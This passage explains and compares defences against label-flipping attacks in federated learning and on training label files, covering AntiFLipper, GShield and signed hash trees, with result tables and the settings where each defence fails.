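In federated learning, the server can't inspect the labels, so it has to identify the participants who flipped them. Scoring participants by how accurately the shared model predicts their local labels penalises honest ones who hold difficult classes. *AntiFLipper* corrects for this by having each participant report how many examples it has in each class and how many of those the model predicts correctly.

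The server combines these counts to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates the accuracy each participant should report. If the model gets 50% of cats and 90% of cars right, a participant whose labels are 80% cats and 20% cars should report 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%). A report of 57% gives little cause for suspicion, but if the participant reports 20%, many of its labels may be wrong.

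Malicious participants can lie by reporting results for their original labels, so the server also checks whether each participant's update changes the model's last layer in a very different direction than the other updates do. It gives less weight to suspicious participants and excludes those it flags repeatedly, up to 40% of all participants.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when 8 of 20 participants swapped labels between pairs of classes. The counts combine three runs.

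| Mix of classes across participants | Attackers' reports | Attackers excluded | Honest participants excluded | Accuracy | Accuracy with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven | Truthful | 24 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Moderately uneven | Faked | 24 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Very uneven | Truthful | 23 of 24 | 0 of 36 | 49.1% | 43.8% |
| Very uneven | Faked | 1 of 24 | about 2 of 36 | 43.1% | 43.8% |

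"Truthful" attackers report the model's accuracy on their flipped labels. In the first setting, the defence cut the attack success rate from 32.8% to 3.2%. The best competing method reached 69.2% accuracy and needed 100 trusted images at the server.

The defence failed against faked reports when classes were spread very unevenly across participants. A few participants then hold most of the examples of each class, so attackers can supply much of the data that the server uses to judge them. Honest updates also differ so much that checking the direction of updates detects little. Without attackers, the defence lowered accuracy in this setting from 57.6% to 54.3%.

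An attack on one rare class could be harder to detect than these swaps. If the source class makes up 2% of a malicious participant's data, flipping every label in that class can lower the reported accuracy by only about two points. *AntiFLipper* tested only attacks that affected all ten classes.

*GShield* assumes that no attackers take part in the first 5 to 15 rounds of training. During these rounds, the server groups similar updates and treats the larger, denser group as normal. It later rejects updates that differ too much from this pattern. An attacker who takes part from the start could influence what the server treats as normal.

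The tests of *GShield* flipped one class to another and measured recall on the source class. The table shows results with 25% of participants malicious after five safe rounds. It compares the defence on each dataset with Krum, an older method that keeps the update closest to most of the others.

| Dataset | Source recall, Krum | Source recall, GShield | F1, Krum | F1, GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
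| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% | 0.711 | 0.876 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 54.0% | 83.7% | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.5% | 92.3% | 0.837 | 0.863 |
| EMNIST (digits) | 86.8% | 97.9% | 0.976 | 0.984 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the two defences differed by only 0.006 in F1 but by almost 30 points in source class recall. A developer choosing by F1 would have little reason to prefer either. The *GShield* and *AntiFLipper* papers share no dataset, so their results don't show which method protects a class better.

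### Signing and hashing label files

Developers can also make it harder to change labels unnoticed. Dahme proposes calculating a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, from each training example's identifier, label, recording and features. A program combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single code represents the whole dataset. The developer signs this code, and the training program recalculates it and stops if it doesn't match. Changing one truck label to "car" would change the final code, so the check would have caught the 48 flips in Dahme's attack if they were made after signing.

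This check works equally well for rare and common classes, needs no trusted test set and deletes no correct examples. But it protects only the labels that the developer signed, including any wrong ones that came from an annotator, an antivirus engine or a user's report. File checks also miss changes made during training, and *(A)iSpy* demonstrated in July 2026 that compromised training software can flip labels then.
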